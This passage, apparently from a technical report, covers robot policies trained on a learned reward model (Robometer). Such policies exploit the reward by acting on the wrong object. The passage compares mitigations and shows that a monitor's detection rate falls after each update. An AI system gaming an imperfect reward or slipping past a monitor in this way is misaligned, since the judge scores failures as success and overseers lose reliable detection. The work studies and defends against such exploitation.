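Limiting the optimisation can prevent the collapse seen when optimisation is strong, but it doesn't separate good changes from bad ones. In their second set of drawer experiments, Luo and colleagues measured success and wrong-object failures at several points in training on Robometer. A quarter of the way through, success had risen by 1.1 percentage points and wrong-object failures by 0.7. By the end, they had risen by 8.4 and 3.8 points. Stopping early would have avoided some wrong-object failures but given up most of the improvement in success. Restricting the policy to motions it could already produce wasn't enough either, since the worst result came from choosing among just 24 noise inputs.

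Averaging several judges, an *ensemble*, reduces random error. If m judges have independent errors of equal size, the error variance falls from σ_e² to σ_e²/m. In the first example, four judges would raise the fraction of a high score that reflects real quality from 0.5 to 0.8. But if the correlation between any two judges' errors is ρ, the variance is

σ_e² · [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]

With a correlation of 0.5, four judges raise the fraction only to 0.62, and no number of judges can raise it above 0.67. Kwok and colleagues found that an ensemble made their verifier more accurate, but that doesn't show whether it would stay accurate when used as a training reward. Combining Robometer with RoboReward would help little on the drawer task, because both rate the wrong drawer about as highly as the right one.

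### Labels from the policy's own rollouts

Correct labels on the kinds of failure that optimisation tends to create helped most. Luo and colleagues trained a simple success classifier on 384 labelled drawer rollouts, including 288 from policies that earlier training had produced. They compared the classifier with Robometer as a reward, starting from the same policy for both rewards.

| Reward | Change in success | Change in wrong-object failures |
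|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +8.4 points | +3.8 points |
| Success classifier | +15.8 points | −1.2 points |
| Robometer multiplied by the classifier | +15.5 points | −0.6 points |

The classifier worked just as well without Robometer. Its labels came from the simulator, so a company would need people to supply them for a real kitchen. The company would also need a new classifier for each task.

Designers can use a smaller set of labels to predict, before training, whether wrong-object failures will become more common. They run the initial policy, label the outcomes, and compare the average reward for wrong-object failures with that of the rollouts those failures could replace. If the failures score higher, training will probably make them more common. This comparison took 120 to 512 rollouts, while a single training run took 5,040. It predicted the result correctly in all nine of Luo and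 colleagues' main studies, and in seven of those they made the prediction before training.

The most striking of those predictions concerned a robot that had to stack a bright red cube on a block, with another cube nearby. When the other cube was nearly the same red, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from one of the two positions, whichever cube that was. The researchers therefore predicted that training would increase wrong-object stacks if the wrong cube stood in that position, but not if the cubes swapped places. Wrong-object stacks rose from 20% to 69% in the first arrangement and disappeared in the second. In a third arrangement, the wrong cube stood in the favoured position but was blue in half of the training attempts. When it was blue, Robometer's score depended more on which cube the robot stacked than on where that cube had stood. The researchers predicted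 no increase, and wrong-object stacks again disappeared. The check can miss behaviour that the initial policy never produces, and its results so far come from the team that designed it and cover only two tasks.

In simulation, Luo and colleagues corrected the reward without using any labels. After each rollout, they put every object that the instruction didn't name back in its original place, rendered the images again and scored the new images with Robometer, so opening the wrong drawer earned nothing. Training on this reward raised success at the drawer task by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, about the same as training on the true measure. On the real arm, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 11% of trials. The method needs a simulator that can move objects back, so it can't correct scores from recordings made in the owner's kitchen.

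### Recalibrating after each update

The monitor needs a new threshold after each round of training, as it does after any other policy update. Recalibrating can restore the false-alarm rate but not the detection rate, because training also changes the mix of failures. In the first drawer experiment, wrong-object failures rose from 17% of all failures before training on Robometer to 34% afterwards. Even if Robometer separated each kind of failure from successes as well as before, its overall AUROC would fall from 0.85 to about 0.79, because it handles wrong-object failures badly and they now make up a larger share.

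After every update, the designer therefore has to measure separately how often the monitor detects wrong-object failures, using new labels that record which object the robot acted on. An overall detection rate from before the update is a poor guide to how well the monitor works once training has removed the failures that were easy to detect.
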